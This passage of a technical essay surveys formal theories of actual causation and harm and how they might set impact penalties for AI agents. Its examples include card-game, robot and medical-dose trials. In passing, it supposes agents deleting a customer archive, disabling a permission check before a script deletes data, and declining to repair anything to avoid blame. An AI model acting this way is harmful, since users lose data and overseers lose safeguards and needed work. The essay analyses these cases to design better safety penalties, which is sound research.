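| Andreas and Günther, 2025 | Only if the job's being scheduled is deviant | Only if the job's being scheduled is deviant | Yes | Yes | No |

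All of these verdicts are relative to the chosen model, and two reasonable models of the same event can give different ones.

Double prevention is the only case on which all the definitions agree, and the but-for test already works there. The early-preemption column is the most awkward for a designer. Under Beckers and Vennekens's definition, the agent is not a cause if the job is perfectly reliable. Under the Halpern–Pearl definitions it is a cause, but so is the agent that merely picked a server, unless a ranking of normality is added.

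### The cost of an answer

Checking a proposed cause can take a very long time. AC2 requires some choice of frozen variables and alternative values that prevents the outcome. Such a choice can be checked quickly once found, which puts AC2 in the class NP. AC3 is the reverse, because a single smaller cause proves that the proposed one fails. The class DP contains problems that combine one condition of each kind. Checking a cause under the modified definition is DP-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem in that class. All known methods for such problems take exponential time in the worst case. A model with 100 variables has about 10³⁰ sets of variables that could be frozen.

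If the candidate cause is a single action, AC3 holds automatically, but the tester must still do the search that AC2 requires. The 2001 version is in general even harder to test, because for each set of imagined values the tester must also check the effect of restoring every combination of the remaining variables.

Causes are easy to check in some models. For example, a fault tree has no "not", so removing a component failure can never make the system fail. To confirm that 41 reports are a cause, a program removes all 41 and checks that the server survives, then restores each one on its own and checks that the server fails again. This takes 42 evaluations. But the archive equations contain a "not", since the job erases files only if the agent hasn't.

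Finding every cause takes more work than checking one. *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* (Woydt, Kersting and colleagues, 2026) presents TrAC, an algorithm for doing this under the modified definition. TrAC starts from the opposite outcome, such as the bottle staying whole, and works backwards through the equations to collect every combination of values compatible with it. For each candidate cause, it then looks for a combination in which the frozen variables have their actual values. Woydt and colleagues prove that this finds all the causes and only the causes. For the bottle, it finds two, Suzy's throw and her rock's hit.

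The tests of TrAC used random models with up to 15 variables, far fewer than the number of steps in the longest Who&When logs, and TrAC's worst-case computation still grows exponentially. Neither TrAC nor any other method that lists each cause separately could handle the 100 reports, because there are 2 × 10²⁸ causes.

### From a verdict to a penalty

Freezing facts would correct some mistakes of a noop baseline. In the winding road example, if we freeze the fact that the car didn't crash, the seat stays clean under the noop, so the coffee spill counts as the agent's effect.

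Like the NESS test, though, these definitions give only a yes or a no, and a penalty needs an amount. If the designer sets the penalty to the full value of whatever the agent caused, the penalty for deleting the archive is 100 whether the job was due in five minutes or didn't exist. For the 100 reports, if she penalizes only full causes, each agent's penalty is zero, as under the but-for test. If she also penalizes parts of causes, each agent's penalty is the whole loss, as under the NESS test.

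Freezing facts can also attribute too much to an agent. The agent receives a penalty of 100 for picking the first server, although the company ordered the deletion and the second server would have carried it out. It also receives a penalty of 100 for doing nothing. In that case *E₁* is 0, and if we freeze it there and suppose that the agent had picked the first server, neither server erases the files. The agent receives the same penalty either way, so the penalty gives it no reason to prefer one option over the other.

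The same freedom can make a harmless act count as preventing a loss that was never going to happen. Suppose an agent copies an archive, and the storage system deletes an original only when a copy exists. If we hold the deletion fixed and remove the copy, the data are lost, so copying counts as a cause of the data's survival, though they were never in danger. Halpern discusses a similar case in which an assassin poisons the coffee only because a bodyguard has already added the antidote. All three Halpern–Pearl versions count the antidote as a cause of survival there, and Halpern again needs normality to avoid this result. An impact penalty that counts prevention would therefore penalize the agent for making a copy, and a reward for preventing losses would encourage it to set up apparent losses to prevent.

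AC2 also allows any alternative value of *X*, so an idle agent counts as causing every harm that one of its available actions would have stopped, including the explosion it could have prevented by guessing 100 digits. Beckers and colleagues restate the definition so that a claim must name the alternative, as in "*X* = *x* rather than *X* = *x′* caused the outcome". A designer could require *x′* to be the noop. An idle agent would then never be penalized, but an agent that picked the first server would still get a penalty of 100, because that penalty comes from freezing *E₂*.

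## Measuring harm with causal models, and trials with learning agents

A designer can use a definition of actual cause to determine whether an agent brought something about, but not whether the result was bad for anyone, or how bad. Two formal accounts of harm, both written with AI systems in mind, add a measure of how well off a person is. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) starts from counterfactual dependence, while Beckers and colleagues use the modified Halpern–Pearl definition.

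### Two treatments with the same recovery rate

Richens and colleagues imagine a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, whose disease runs its usual course. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20% through an allergic reaction, which is equally likely in patients who would have recovered untreated and in those who wouldn't. For every 100 patients, the averages are:

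| | Survivors | Saved by the treatment | Killed by the treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 50 | – | – |
| Treatment 1 | 80 | 30 | 0 |
| Treatment 2 | 80 | 40 | 10 |

An agent that looks only at recovery rates has no reason to prefer either treatment. Doctors prefer treatment 1, according to Richens and colleagues, because nobody dies after it who would have lived without it. To capture this, they define the harm done by an action *a* as

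*h* = Σ *P*(*Ȳ* = *y′* | *a*, *x*, *y*) · max{0, *U*(*ā*, *x*, *y′*) − *U*(*a*, *x*, *y*)}

Here *x* is the context, such as the patient's medical history, *y* is what actually happened, and *U* is the person's utility. The designer compares the action taken with a default action *ā*, and *Ȳ* is the outcome the same person would have had under *ā*. The sum runs over every possible value *y′* of *Ȳ*, and the maximum drops the cases where the person would have been no better off under *ā*. If *U* is 1 for survival and 0 for death, the expected harm is 0 for treatment 1 and 0.1 for treatment 2.

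Swapping the two utilities in the harm formula gives a formula for benefit. Expected benefit minus expected harm always equals the gain in expected utility over the default, which here is 0.3 for both treatments (0.3 − 0 for treatment 1 and 0.4 − 0.1 for treatment 2). An agent that maximizes expected utility will therefore accept any amount of extra harm for an equal amount of extra benefit. Richens and colleagues have the agent maximize *U* − *λh* instead, and any positive *λ* makes it choose treatment 1.

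This has the same form as the general impact penalty, with the default action as the baseline and *h* as the deviation measure. But *h* counts only losses in the person's own utility, and it compares each patient with the same patient under the default rather than comparing averages. Krakovna and colleagues proposed fixing the simulation's random numbers to make this kind of comparison in the example of the person who sometimes knocks over a vase.

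Avoiding harm is different from avoiding risk. In another example, Alice makes an investment that will return $100 on average, with a standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can multiply the investment by up to 20, make a trade that adds $10 for certain, or cancel and return her $80. An agent that subtracts a multiple of the variance from the expected return never makes the trade, however heavily it weights the variance. It treats the market's fluctuations as if it had caused them, and if the weight on variance is high enough, it cancels the investment.

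An agent that subtracts *λh* makes the trade only if *λ* is above about 11.9. Below that, it multiplies the investment by 20, so a loss of $100 becomes a loss of $2,000. Multiplying the investment raises the expected return from $100 to $2,000, while the expected harm is only about $158 because Alice loses money in fewer than one case in six. A designer would therefore need a large *λ* to make the agent cautious.

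### What outcome data leave out

Richens and colleagues call an objective factual if it scores only the action, the context and the outcome that occurred. Ordinary rewards and human ratings are factual. Richens and colleagues call an action strictly harmful if some other action has at least as much expected utility and less expected harm. Their main theorem applies when no choice among the default and two other actions settles by itself which outcome the person would prefer. In that case, for any factual objective, some change in how actions lead to outcomes exists after which a policy that is best by that objective is strictly harmful, even if the agent retrains in the changed world.

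For example, suppose a designer notices the deaths from treatment 2 and gives it a lower score, so the agent chooses treatment 1. Now suppose the treatments swap roles, so that out of every hundred patients, treatment 1 kills ten who would have lived and treatment 2 kills none. Each still has 80 survivors. The agent's data look the same as before, so it keeps choosing treatment 1.

The theorem guarantees that a bad change exists, but not that it is likely or that the extra harm would be large. An agent that maximizes *U* − *λh* avoids strictly harmful actions in every environment, but only because it knows the causal model. For either treatment, recovery rates alone are compatible with 0 to 20 deaths per 100 among patients who would have lived untreated. Richens and colleagues describe how to compute an upper limit on harm when the model is unknown, but in this case the limit is the same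 for both treatments.

They also applied the formula to aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug, using a model fitted to earlier randomized trials. The model predicts how much a patient's symptoms improve at each daily dose, and the default is a dose of zero. The dose with the greatest expected improvement was 19.3 mg a day. With *λ* at 100, the best dose fell to 17.3 mg. A dose with 0.2% less expected improvement than the maximum halved the expected harm, and one with 2% less cut it by 90%.

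These results are calculated from the model, with no new patients. They assume that the same random factors shape a patient's response with and without the drug, which is hard to check because no patient can be observed under both conditions. Richens and colleagues then changed the model so that untreated patients varied a great deal and treated patients varied less. In this version, an agent that penalized variance chose a dose with less expected improvement and more expected harm than the dose that maximized expected improvement.

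### Choosing the default and the path

The formula can't be applied until someone specifies a default action. If Alice decides not to give Bob a set of golf clubs, the natural default is that she keeps them, so she hasn't harmed him. If she is a shop clerk and Bob has already paid for the clubs, the natural default is that she hands them over, so keeping them harms him. Similarly, on this account, a doctor whose guidelines require treatment harms a dying patient by not treating them, but a bystander who doesn't treat the patient does no harm. The default plays the same role here that norms played in the case of the agent that promised to watch a disk.

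The formula also fails when a backup would have caused the same loss. If Alice steals Bob's clubs a moment before Eve would have stolen them, the formula gives a harm of zero because Bob would have lost them anyway. Richens and colleagues handle such cases with a path-specific version, which lets the default action affect the outcome only through chosen links in the causal model and holds the inputs along all other links at their actual values. If the designer blocks the link from Alice's theft to Eve's decision, Eve still doesn't steal, Bob keeps his clubs, and the harm from Alice's theft is the full value of the clubs. The same method gives the deletion at 10:00 a harm of 100, because the job still erases nothing when the agent's command is removed.

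Two other cases from Richens and colleagues show that the measured harm depends on which causal paths are included. In the first, Alice steals $1 from Bob, which stops Eve from stealing $2. In the second, Eve is about to torture Bob to death, and Alice, who can't reach them, shoots him so that he dies quickly. Both cases have the same equations, and the outcome for Bob is worth 2 if neither woman acts, 1 if Alice acts and 0 if Eve does. If every path is included, Alice does no harm in either case, since Bob would otherwise have ended up at 0. If Eve's response is held fixed, Alice does a harm of 1 in both. Richens and colleagues want to use the path-specific measure for the theft and the overall measure for the shooting, because Alice fired precisely for the effect on Eve.

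### A default utility instead of a default action

Beckers and colleagues define harm by conditions on a single concrete case. An action harms a person if the first two hold, and strictly harms the person if all three do:

- H1: The person's utility in the actual outcome is below a default utility.
- H2: The action, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.
- H3: That alternative would not in fact have led to something worse.

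"Caused" in H2 means causation under the modified definition, so the tester may hold actual facts fixed, which H3 does not allow. The default utility is what the person could reasonably expect. An American waiter who gets no tip is harmed because tips are a normal part of his income, but a waiter in a country where nobody expects tips is not. Parties can also disagree about the default. For example, a system that reads brain scans may be more accurate overall than doctors but miss a tumour that a doctor would probably have found. If the patient dies, the family can compare the death with what a doctor would have achieved, while the hospital compares it only with outcomes possible under its policy of using the system.

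The car steered Bob into a fence, which left him with a utility of 0.5 against a default of 1. The two sides of the dispute disagree only about H3. H3 fails if the alternative was doing nothing, as the maker says, and holds if the car could have alerted Bob and he would then have swerved.

Whether an action counts as harm can depend on which alternatives the model includes. In a case that Beckers and colleagues take from the philosopher Seana Shiffrin, Veronica pulls Betty from a river and breaks her arm. If the model includes no safer rescue, Veronica did no harm. If it includes one, the verdict depends on whether Betty could expect to come out uninjured or merely alive. An agent's designer also has to decide whether the model should include actions the agent overlooked.

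### Objections on both sides

Beckers and colleagues object that on the rival account an agent that takes the default action can never do harm. Suppose a doctor prescribes the standard medication and the patient has a rare allergic reaction, far worse than the original illness. The obvious default is to follow the guidelines, which the doctor did, so on that account the harm is zero. Richens and colleagues reply that a default is a point of comparison, not a standard of good conduct, and that any action is harmless compared with itself. They argue that to learn whether the medication harmed the patient, we should compare it with no treatment.

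That answers the objection as it applies to definitions, but it helps less with a penalty, because the designer has to choose the default before training. If the default is the standard treatment, the agent can prescribe it without penalty to a patient it knows to be allergic. If the default is no treatment, the agent receives no penalty for neglecting a patient.

The other objection is that Richens and colleagues don't explain how to choose the paths, which lets a modeller tailor the result. They reply that researchers who estimate path-specific effects also choose the paths, and that the default utility is the same kind of input. The comparison is fair, but the theft and the shooting support the objection. The two cases have identical equations, so no rule based only on the equations can select the right paths. Richens and colleagues select them by Alice's reason for acting, but a designer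 can't easily determine an AI agent's reason.

Their own objection to H1 and H2 is that an action can cause a bad outcome without being harmful. Suppose an officer doesn't swim out to a drowning soldier, and an enemy marksman shoots and kills the soldier. If the officer had tried, a second marksman would have killed the soldier instead. But if we hold fixed that the second marksman never fired, the rescue succeeds, so the officer counts as harming a soldier he could not have saved. Lowering the default utility would clear the officer, but it would also clear the marksman who killed the soldier.

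H1 can also be too lenient. If Alice steals from Bob, and Eve gives him the same amount out of pity, Bob is as well off as he expected to be, so H1 implies that Alice did no harm. It would also imply that an agent did no harm by deleting files if an administrator later restored them.

Beckers and colleagues also have a measure of how much harm occurred. As Richens and colleagues present it, the measure compares what happened with the alternative that would have been best for the person in each case. By this measure, the two treatments are equally harmful. Of every 100 patients given treatment 1, 20 die, and 16 of those would have lived on treatment 2. The numbers are the same with the treatments swapped. Richens and colleagues add that searching all alternatives and frozen facts is infeasible for models like their dose model, where the dose can take any value. Beckers and colleagues, however,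 expect models used for questions of harm to be small.

The table applies both accounts to these cases and to the archive, assuming the archive is worth 100 and the customer expects to keep it. "Other causes fixed" means the job, the marksmen or Eve do what they actually did.

| Case | Richens, all paths | Richens, other causes fixed | Beckers, harm | Beckers, strict harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Archive deleted five minutes before the job | 0 | 100 | Yes | Yes |
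| Car steers, compared with doing nothing | 0 | 0.5 | Yes | No |
| Car steers, compared with alerting Bob | 0.5 | 0.5 | Yes | Yes |
| Patient dies after treatment 1 but would have lived on treatment 2 | 0 | 0 | Yes | Yes |
| Officer doesn't attempt the rescue | 0 | 0 | Yes | Yes |
| Stolen money repaid by Eve | 0 | The sum stolen | No | No |

### A camper and a pyromaniac

Herlau (2022), in *Moral reinforcement learning using actual causation*, includes a judgment about causation in a learning agent's reward. The agent is camping in a dry forest. It gets a reward of 10 for making a campfire at a safe spot and 20 for making one at an unsafe spot that is easier to reach. An unsafe fire burns down the forest, which gives a reward of −100. A pyromaniac will eventually burn the forest down anyway. With an ordinary reward, camping safely totals −90 and camping unsafely totals −80, so the agent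 learns to burn the forest itself.

Herlau gives the agent a causal diagram in which the forest burns if the campfire is unsafe or the pyromaniac strikes. After a fire, the program finds its actual causes, using one of the earlier Halpern–Pearl definitions. It then works out how far the agent is to blame for each cause and multiplies the −100 by the largest of these figures. The blame for an event is

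*B* = 1 − *T*/*T⁺*

where *T* is the expected number of steps until the event, given what the agent did, and *T⁺* is the longest the agent could have expected to put it off. If an unsafe campfire starts in one step when the agent could have put it off for 50, the blame is 0.98. If nothing the agent does changes when the pyromaniac strikes, the two times are equal and the blame is 0.

Herlau trained 50 agents of each type and tested each for 100 episodes. The ordinary agents averaged −80.0, which means they always camped unsafely. The agents with the modified reward averaged −90.0 on the original scale, which means they camped safely and the pyromaniac started the fire. These agents estimated their blame at 0.989 for an unsafe campfire and 0.002 for the pyromaniac's fire. With these estimates, unsafe camping is worth about 20 − 98.9 = −78.9 to the agent, and safe camping about 10 − 0.2 = 9.8.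 When Herlau made the effects of actions less reliable, the blame for an unsafe campfire fell to 0.741, which was still enough to make the agent camp safely.

The trial is a weaker test of the definition of cause than it seems. An unsafe campfire ends the episode, usually before the pyromaniac has struck, so the diagram records a fire with only one cause, and the campfire passes the ordinary but-for test. The excuse that the forest was doomed anyway fails because the record stops at the fire, much as a one-step comparison holds the agent responsible for the archive because the job lies beyond its horizon. If both fires started together, the choice of definition would matter, although Herlau calls the practical differences minute. Under the modified definition, the campfire would be only part of a cause.

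The agent also depends on its designer for the diagram, the list of relevant events and the rule that connects them to what happens in the forest. It is tabular, so it works only in a very small world.

### Assigning responsibility within a team

When there are several agents, each one's choice can depend on what it saw the others do. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2022) study this in *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, using a standard model where agents act in a shared world and each sees only part of it. An agent's information state is whatever it bases its next action on.

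They argue that the modified Halpern–Pearl definition is wrong about the following case. A bodyguard can put an antidote in a victim's water or wine, and an assassin watches and poisons whichever drink has no antidote. The bodyguard chooses the water, the assassin poisons the wine, and the victim dies. If the assassin's choice is held fixed, the victim would have lived had the bodyguard chosen the wine. The definition therefore counts the bodyguard's choice as a cause of the death, even though the assassin would have poisoned the water instead.

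Their definition works in three steps:

1. Find a set of actions, with nothing superfluous in it, that would have prevented the outcome if the agents had acted differently.
2. Count an action in the set as a cause if its agent would still have had the same information in the changed scenario.
3. Treat the other actions as background conditions, which the tester changes but does not count as causes.

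In the bodyguard case, changing the assassin's action alone saves the victim, so the bodyguard isn't a cause. In another case, the assassin has two chances to poison the water, takes the first, and would take the second only if the water were still clean. Saving the victim requires changing both choices. But if the assassin hadn't poisoned the water the first time, it would have been clean at the second chance, so only the first choice is a cause.

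An agent that deletes the archive at 10:00, when another agent would have deleted it at 10:05, counts as a cause in the same way. But if a scheduled job would have deleted it at 10:05, and no agent could have cancelled the job, nothing counts as a cause under the definition. The definition changes only what agents do, and the job is part of their environment, so no change to anyone's actions would have saved the archive.

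Triantafyllou and colleagues also adapt Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility. In the original, an assassin who would have tried again is only half responsible, because two actions would have to change to prevent the death, while an assassin with no second plan is fully responsible. An agent could therefore reduce its responsibility by being ready to repeat the harm. Their version doesn't count an agent's own background actions, so both assassins are fully responsible. If somebody else would have made the second attempt, the assassin is still only half responsible.

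They compared the definitions on simulated rounds of Goofspiel, a card game in which players bid for prizes. In games with 12 agent actions, the modified definition broke the information rule for at least two actions in most games, and the but-for test did so for at least three. Correcting for these and related violations changed the agents' degrees of responsibility by a maximum total of between 50% and 112%, depending on the attribution method. These figures show how often the definitions disagree, but not which is right, because the authors chose the rules that define a violation.

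### Searching for causes in card games

Finding every cause takes a lot of computation. *Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs* (Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2023) uses a tree search that spends more time on changes that have looked promising so far. Along each path through the tree, the program picks a time step, an agent and a different action, then either tests the result or adds another change. If a set of changes reverses the outcome, the program skips larger sets that contain it.

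The researchers tested the search on Goofspiel and two trick-taking games, Euchre and Spades, with two agents playing two opponents. In each setting, they ran the search ten times on each of 50 games that the agents lost, considering at most four changed actions at once. With ten cards each, the search needed at most about 420,000 simulated steps to find the exact degrees of responsibility in Euchre and 350,000 in Spades, while a complete search could take more than 10 billion steps in Euchre and 6.2 billion in Spades. In the largest version of Goofspiel, with 13 cards each, the search matched the best known answers in 96% of runs.

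Comparing the method with a complete search overstates its advantage, because much of the complete search goes into proving that no better answer exists. Compared with a plain search that uses the same tree and stops at the right answer, the method typically saved at least 30% of the steps and was almost five times faster in one setting.

All these results assume that the program has complete information about the game's chance events. When it inferred them from the record of play, averaging over ten guesses, the degrees of responsibility it calculated were within 0.25 of the correct values in over 75% of runs. An error of 0.25 is large on a scale where 0.5 means sharing responsibility for the outcome equally with one other agent. More computation didn't remove the error, because the records of many games didn't contain enough information to determine what would have happened otherwise.

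The card players followed fixed strategies, and nobody used their degrees of responsibility to train them. Of the agents in these trials, only Herlau's campers learned from a judgment about causation. None of the trials used a language model.

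## Physical processes and contact as a measure of what an agent did

Recording an agent's physical contact with things takes much less information than the earlier methods. Judging Herlau's campers required a diagram of everything that could burn the forest down, and the searches for causes in card games examined hundreds of thousands of moves that nobody had made. If a robot's arm hit a vase and the vase broke, we can say that the robot broke it without knowing whether a cat would have knocked it over a minute later. Some philosophers define causation itself as a physical process that runs from the cause to the effect.

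### Marks and conserved quantities

To follow a process, we need a way to tell a real process from something that only looks like one. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach gave the example of a rotating lamp that throws a spot of light on a distant wall. The spot moves as smoothly as a rolling ball, but its position at one moment doesn't affect its position at the next, because new light from the lamp forms the spot each time. If the wall is far enough away, the spot can move faster than light.

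In 1984 Wesley Salmon suggested testing whether a process is causal by whether it can carry a mark, meaning a local change to its structure. A scratched ball stays scratched as it rolls. A spot of light moving along a wall turns red where someone holds a red filter in front of the wall, but it is white again as soon as it moves on. Kistler reports two problems with this test. When a passenger holds a flag out of a car window, the car's shadow carries the shape of the flag along a wall, although a shadow is not a causal process. The test also seems circular, because a mark is a change that a causal interaction makes, and an interaction is causal if it leaves a mark.

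Dowe uses conserved quantities instead of marks. The total of a conserved quantity, such as energy, momentum or electric charge, stays the same in a closed system. In his theory, a causal process is the path through space and time of an object that has a conserved quantity. A causal interaction is a crossing of two such paths where the objects exchange a conserved quantity.

This measure identifies the cause in preemption cases without a forecast. Suzy's rock gave momentum to the bottle, and Billy's rock flew through the air where the bottle had been. The result would be the same if Billy had thrown the Smart Rock, because only the actual exchange of momentum counts.

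The theory also applies to causes that make their effects less likely. Kistler's example is a radioactive nucleus that can turn into radon by way of either radium or astatine. Radon is less likely by the astatine route, but when an astatine nucleus does decay into radon, that decay is the cause. Likewise, the agent that replaced a reliable deletion job with its own unreliable command caused the deletion if the command worked.

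Backups are still a problem in one respect. Kistler discusses brain cells called microglia, which clear away debris before other cells, the astrocytes, can do it. The microglia pass energy and momentum to the debris, but the astrocytes pass on some energy too, because neighboring objects exchange a little all the time. In the same way, Billy's rock reflected some light onto the bottle. A process theory can dismiss the backup only after someone has specified which exchanges count.

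### What a robot could have moved

Seitzer, Schölkopf and Martius (2021), in *Causal Influence Detection for Improving Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning*, worked on a related problem for simulated robots. An arm can move an object only when it is close enough to touch it, and they wanted a program to recognize those moments. Let *s* be the current state, *A* the arm's action and *S′* the object's next state. Their measure, causal action influence, is

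*C*(*s*) = *I*(*S′*; *A* | *S* = *s*) = E[*D*(*P*(*S′* | *s*, *a*) ‖ *P*(*S′* | *s*))]

Here *I* is mutual information, the amount by which knowing the action reduces uncertainty about the object. On the right, *D* measures how much the forecast for one action *a* differs from the forecast averaged over all actions, and E averages *D* over actions chosen at random.

Suppose an arm beside a vase has four possible actions, one of which knocks the vase over. The influence is

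¼ log₂ 4 + ¾ log₂ (4/3) ≈ 0.81 bits

If the arm is across the room, none of its actions affects the vase and the influence is 0.

The figure of 0.81 is the same whether the arm then knocks the vase over or draws back. Seitzer and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. Under their but-for test, an arm that moves away from an object counts as a cause of the object's position, because some other action would have moved the object. They can therefore tell whether the agent has influence in a given state, but not which of its actions are causes. They chose this test over a comparison with the normal course of events because that course can be hard to compute, and some agents have no action that avoids affecting the world.

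Seitzer and colleagues' program trains a neural network to predict the object's next state, then compares its predictions for 64 random actions. On a pick-and-place task, it identified the states where the arm had influence with an average precision of 0.96, where 1 is perfect. A rule that only checked whether the simulator reported contact scored 0.77. But Seitzer and colleagues had labeled those states by how far the arm could move in one step. The contact rule instead detected whether the arm did touch the object, which is closer to production.

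They then used influence as a reward, which is the opposite of an impact penalty. With no other reward, the robot learned to grasp the object, lift it and hold it in the air within 2,000 episodes. Adding influence to the task reward let the robot reach a 60% success rate four times faster. They also used influence to choose which past episodes the robot relearned from, and compared it with a method that ranks episodes by the energy passed from the arm to the object, which is Dowe's kind of quantity. Influence did as well or better without access to the simulator's physics, though the comparison only shows which episodes are useful for training.

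Used as a penalty, the measure would keep a robot away from vases altogether, because it depends on what the robot could do, as attainable utility does. A designer could instead use the chosen action's own term in the average as the penalty. Seitzer and colleagues use this term to pick actions for exploration. The penalty would then be 2 bits for knocking the vase over and about 0.42 bits for each of the other actions. But this is still a test of dependence, with a random action as the baseline, so if the shelf were collapsing and the vase was going to fall in that step whatever the arm did, the penalty for knocking it over would be zero.

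### Which objects mattered

Chuck, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) argue in *Automated Discovery of Functional Actual Causes in Complex Environments* that definitions of actual cause count too many things as causes. Suppose a robot pushes a block across a table in a room full of other objects. Any of those objects could have been in the block's way, so under these definitions the position of every one counts as a cause of the block's movement.

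In their other example, a chatbot repeats whatever a user types, and an engineer can take any of 1,000 actions, one of which crashes the bot. When a user types something offensive and the bot repeats it, the engineer's action is a cause under the modified Halpern–Pearl definition, because crashing the bot would have prevented the output. Chuck and colleagues point out that a learning agent in the engineer's place would always crash the bot if there was any chance of an offensive output.

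They respond by dividing the possible situations into regions, in each of which only certain variables affect the outcome. For instance, the block's next position depends only on the pusher when the obstacle is out of the way, but on both the pusher and the obstacle when the obstacle is in the way. A set of variables is a functional actual cause if it passes the but-for test with suitable actual facts held fixed and the actual situation lies in the region where only those variables matter.

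The division has to explain as many situations as possible with as few variables as possible. In a toy world with 12 combinations of mover and obstacle, the obstacle is a cause only in the two where it blocks the mover. The engineer is a cause only if he crashes the bot. That is sensible for a bystander, but an engineer whose job was to shut the bot down when it turned offensive wouldn't count as a cause either.

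The JACI algorithm learns the regions from records of what happened, with no interventions. One neural network takes a situation as input and picks the variables that matter, and another predicts the outcome from those variables alone. Training penalizes both prediction errors and the number of variables picked.

Chuck and colleagues tested JACI in a world where a robot pushes a block among obstacles, and in a small version of Breakout, a game in which a ball bounces off a paddle to hit bricks. Its error rate was 13% for pushing and 3.6% for Breakout, compared with 22% and 10% for the best of three other methods. Pushing is harder because the block stays still both when nothing touches it and when an obstacle holds it in place against a push. Without careful tuning, the algorithm can also produce the useless result that nothing matters or that everything does.

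The correct answers came from the simulators' records of which objects had interacted. In these worlds, JACI therefore learned to infer contact from how objects moved, which is close to tracking production. Its underlying definition still contains a but-for clause. Chuck and colleagues report that the definition handles textbook cases of preemption, but say that preemption doesn't arise in worlds like these, where each state follows directly from the one before. In the archive case, the definition would count the agent's command as a cause because the job lies beyond the next step, which is also why a one-step penalty catches the command.

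### The action that started the process

Contact at one instant is a poor measure of effects that build up over time. *On the Semantics of Primary Cause in Hybrid Dynamic Domains* (Khan, Mehmood and Zilles, 2026) defines causes in settings where some things change suddenly and others continuously. In its example, a nuclear plant overheats at a rate that depends on whether a pipe has ruptured, the cooling system has failed, or both.

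| Time (seconds) | Event | Core temperature | Rise per second afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | A pipe ruptures | −50 | 35 |
| 15 | The cooling system fails | 300 | 100 |
| 20 | Somebody measures the radiation | 800 | 100 |
| 26 | Somebody repairs the pipe | 1,400 | 55 |

The core reaches 1,000 degrees at 22 seconds. The last action before that is the radiation measurement, which changes nothing. Khan and colleagues give two definitions of the primary cause and prove that they agree. The first starts from the conditions in force when the temperature crosses the threshold, here a ruptured pipe and failed cooling, and defines the primary cause as the action that brought those conditions about. The second, which they call production-based, defines it as an action in the actual sequence that contributed directly to the effect. Under both definitions, the primary cause is the cooling failure.

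Neither definition depends on what would have happened without the action, so a later backup cause doesn't change the result. For a sudden change such as the loss of the archive, the cause is the action that made the files disappear, provided nothing restored them afterwards. Here that is the agent's command, not the 10:05 job.

Khan and colleagues relate their definitions to the but-for test. Suppose nobody repairs the pipe and we look at the plant after 40 seconds. Without the cooling failure, the rupture alone would have heated the core to 1,000 degrees by 35 seconds, so the cooling failure doesn't pass the ordinary but-for test. Their modified test replaces the primary cause with a noop, checks whether another action has become the primary cause, replaces that one too, and repeats until none is left. In this case, the core never heats up after these replacements. They admit that passing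 this test doesn't prove a definition correct, because a definition that always named the last action would also pass.

The account is also limited to direct causes, actions taken one at a time, and conditions on a single quantity. Someone has to write the equations, because it includes no method for learning them. If the 100 midnight reports started one after another, the 60th would get all the blame. An earlier version for sudden changes does include indirect causes, but under it, repairing a cooling system is a cause of the system's second failure, since a broken system can't fail again until it is repaired. An agent penalized for indirect causes might decline to repair anything.

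"Production" also means something weaker here than it does for Hall or Dowe. A cooling system that fails gives the core no energy. It stops removing the heat that the core keeps producing, so Dowe counts the failure as a disabled safeguard and not a genuine cause.

The table applies the four approaches to earlier cases. In the last column, an agent disables a permission check at 10:00 and a contractor's script deletes the archive at 14:00.

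| Approach | Arm draws back from a vase | Archive deleted before the job | Disabled permission check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange of a conserved quantity | No effect on the vase | The agent, if a command can count as a process | The script only |
| Causal action influence | Same score as knocking it over | Same score whether or not the agent deletes | Influence over the setting, not over the archive |
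| Functional actual cause | The arm is not a cause | The agent's command | The script's command and the check being off |
| Primary cause | The arm is not a cause | The agent's command | The script's command |

### Where energy misleads

A penalty on energy would apply to nearly everything a robot does. A robot that draws 200 watts gives off 720,000 joules of heat in an hour, even if it stands still. Boiling a liter of water takes about 335,000 joules, while pushing a vase off a table might take 3 joules. Most of the energy that breaks the vase comes from gravity during the fall, just as the energy of Pam's brick came from the catapult.

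Kistler answers the objection that exchanges are everywhere by starting from the effect. Someone explaining a broken vase can follow the processes that ended in its breaking and ignore the warm air. This works for an investigator, who already knows what broke. A designer setting a penalty in advance would have to list the effects that matter, and impact penalties exist because nobody can write that list. She could use contact only to decide who made a change, and use a deviation measure to decide how large it was. That avoids the absurd penalty for tea, though the robot would still need a rule for which contacts to ignore.

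In software, tracing energy doesn't even help decide whose change it was. In an example Kistler discusses, Mary asks Peter to stand up, and he does. Sound waves carried energy from her to him, but he stood up because of what she said. Likewise, a command to list the archive's files and a command to delete them reach the storage system as nearly identical signals, and the energy for erasing the files comes from the system's own power supply. Kistler concludes that an account of causation must include the influence of properties, such as the content of a message, as well as the transfer of energy. He would add this influence through a causal model, which again requires asking what a different message would have done.

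When an agent disables a safeguard and harm follows, there is no physical exchange between the agent and the harm. Dowe's quasi-causation covers such cases only through a but-for clause, which depends on what would have happened if the agent had not acted. A designer who adopted a process theory to avoid forecasting what would have happened would still need such a forecast for every alarm, lock and permission check.

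### Following labels through a log

A software designer could use a label in place of energy. Suppose the storage system labels every command with the name of the agent that issued it. Any process the command starts inherits the label, and the log records the label whenever a file changes. The log then lists the erasure at 10:00 under the agent's name, and it shows that the 10:05 job ran under the scheduler's name and erased nothing. If the agent sets a timer that erases the archive later, the log still lists the erasure under the agent's name, and this doesn't require simulating the future.

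In CHIEF and EMFA, a language model has to infer such links from the log afterwards. Labels would let the system record them as they happen.

Such a label is one of Salmon's marks and has some of the same problems. A monthly report that quotes the agent's log entries contains the agent's name without being the agent's work, much as the car's shadow has the shape of the flag. The system therefore has to attach labels itself instead of searching for names in text. Labels also spread. If the agent corrects one price in a list that 500 programs read, everything those programs then do with the list is labeled with the agent's name, whether or not the price mattered. To find out whether it mattered, someone has to restore the old price and run the programs again, which is the but-for test.

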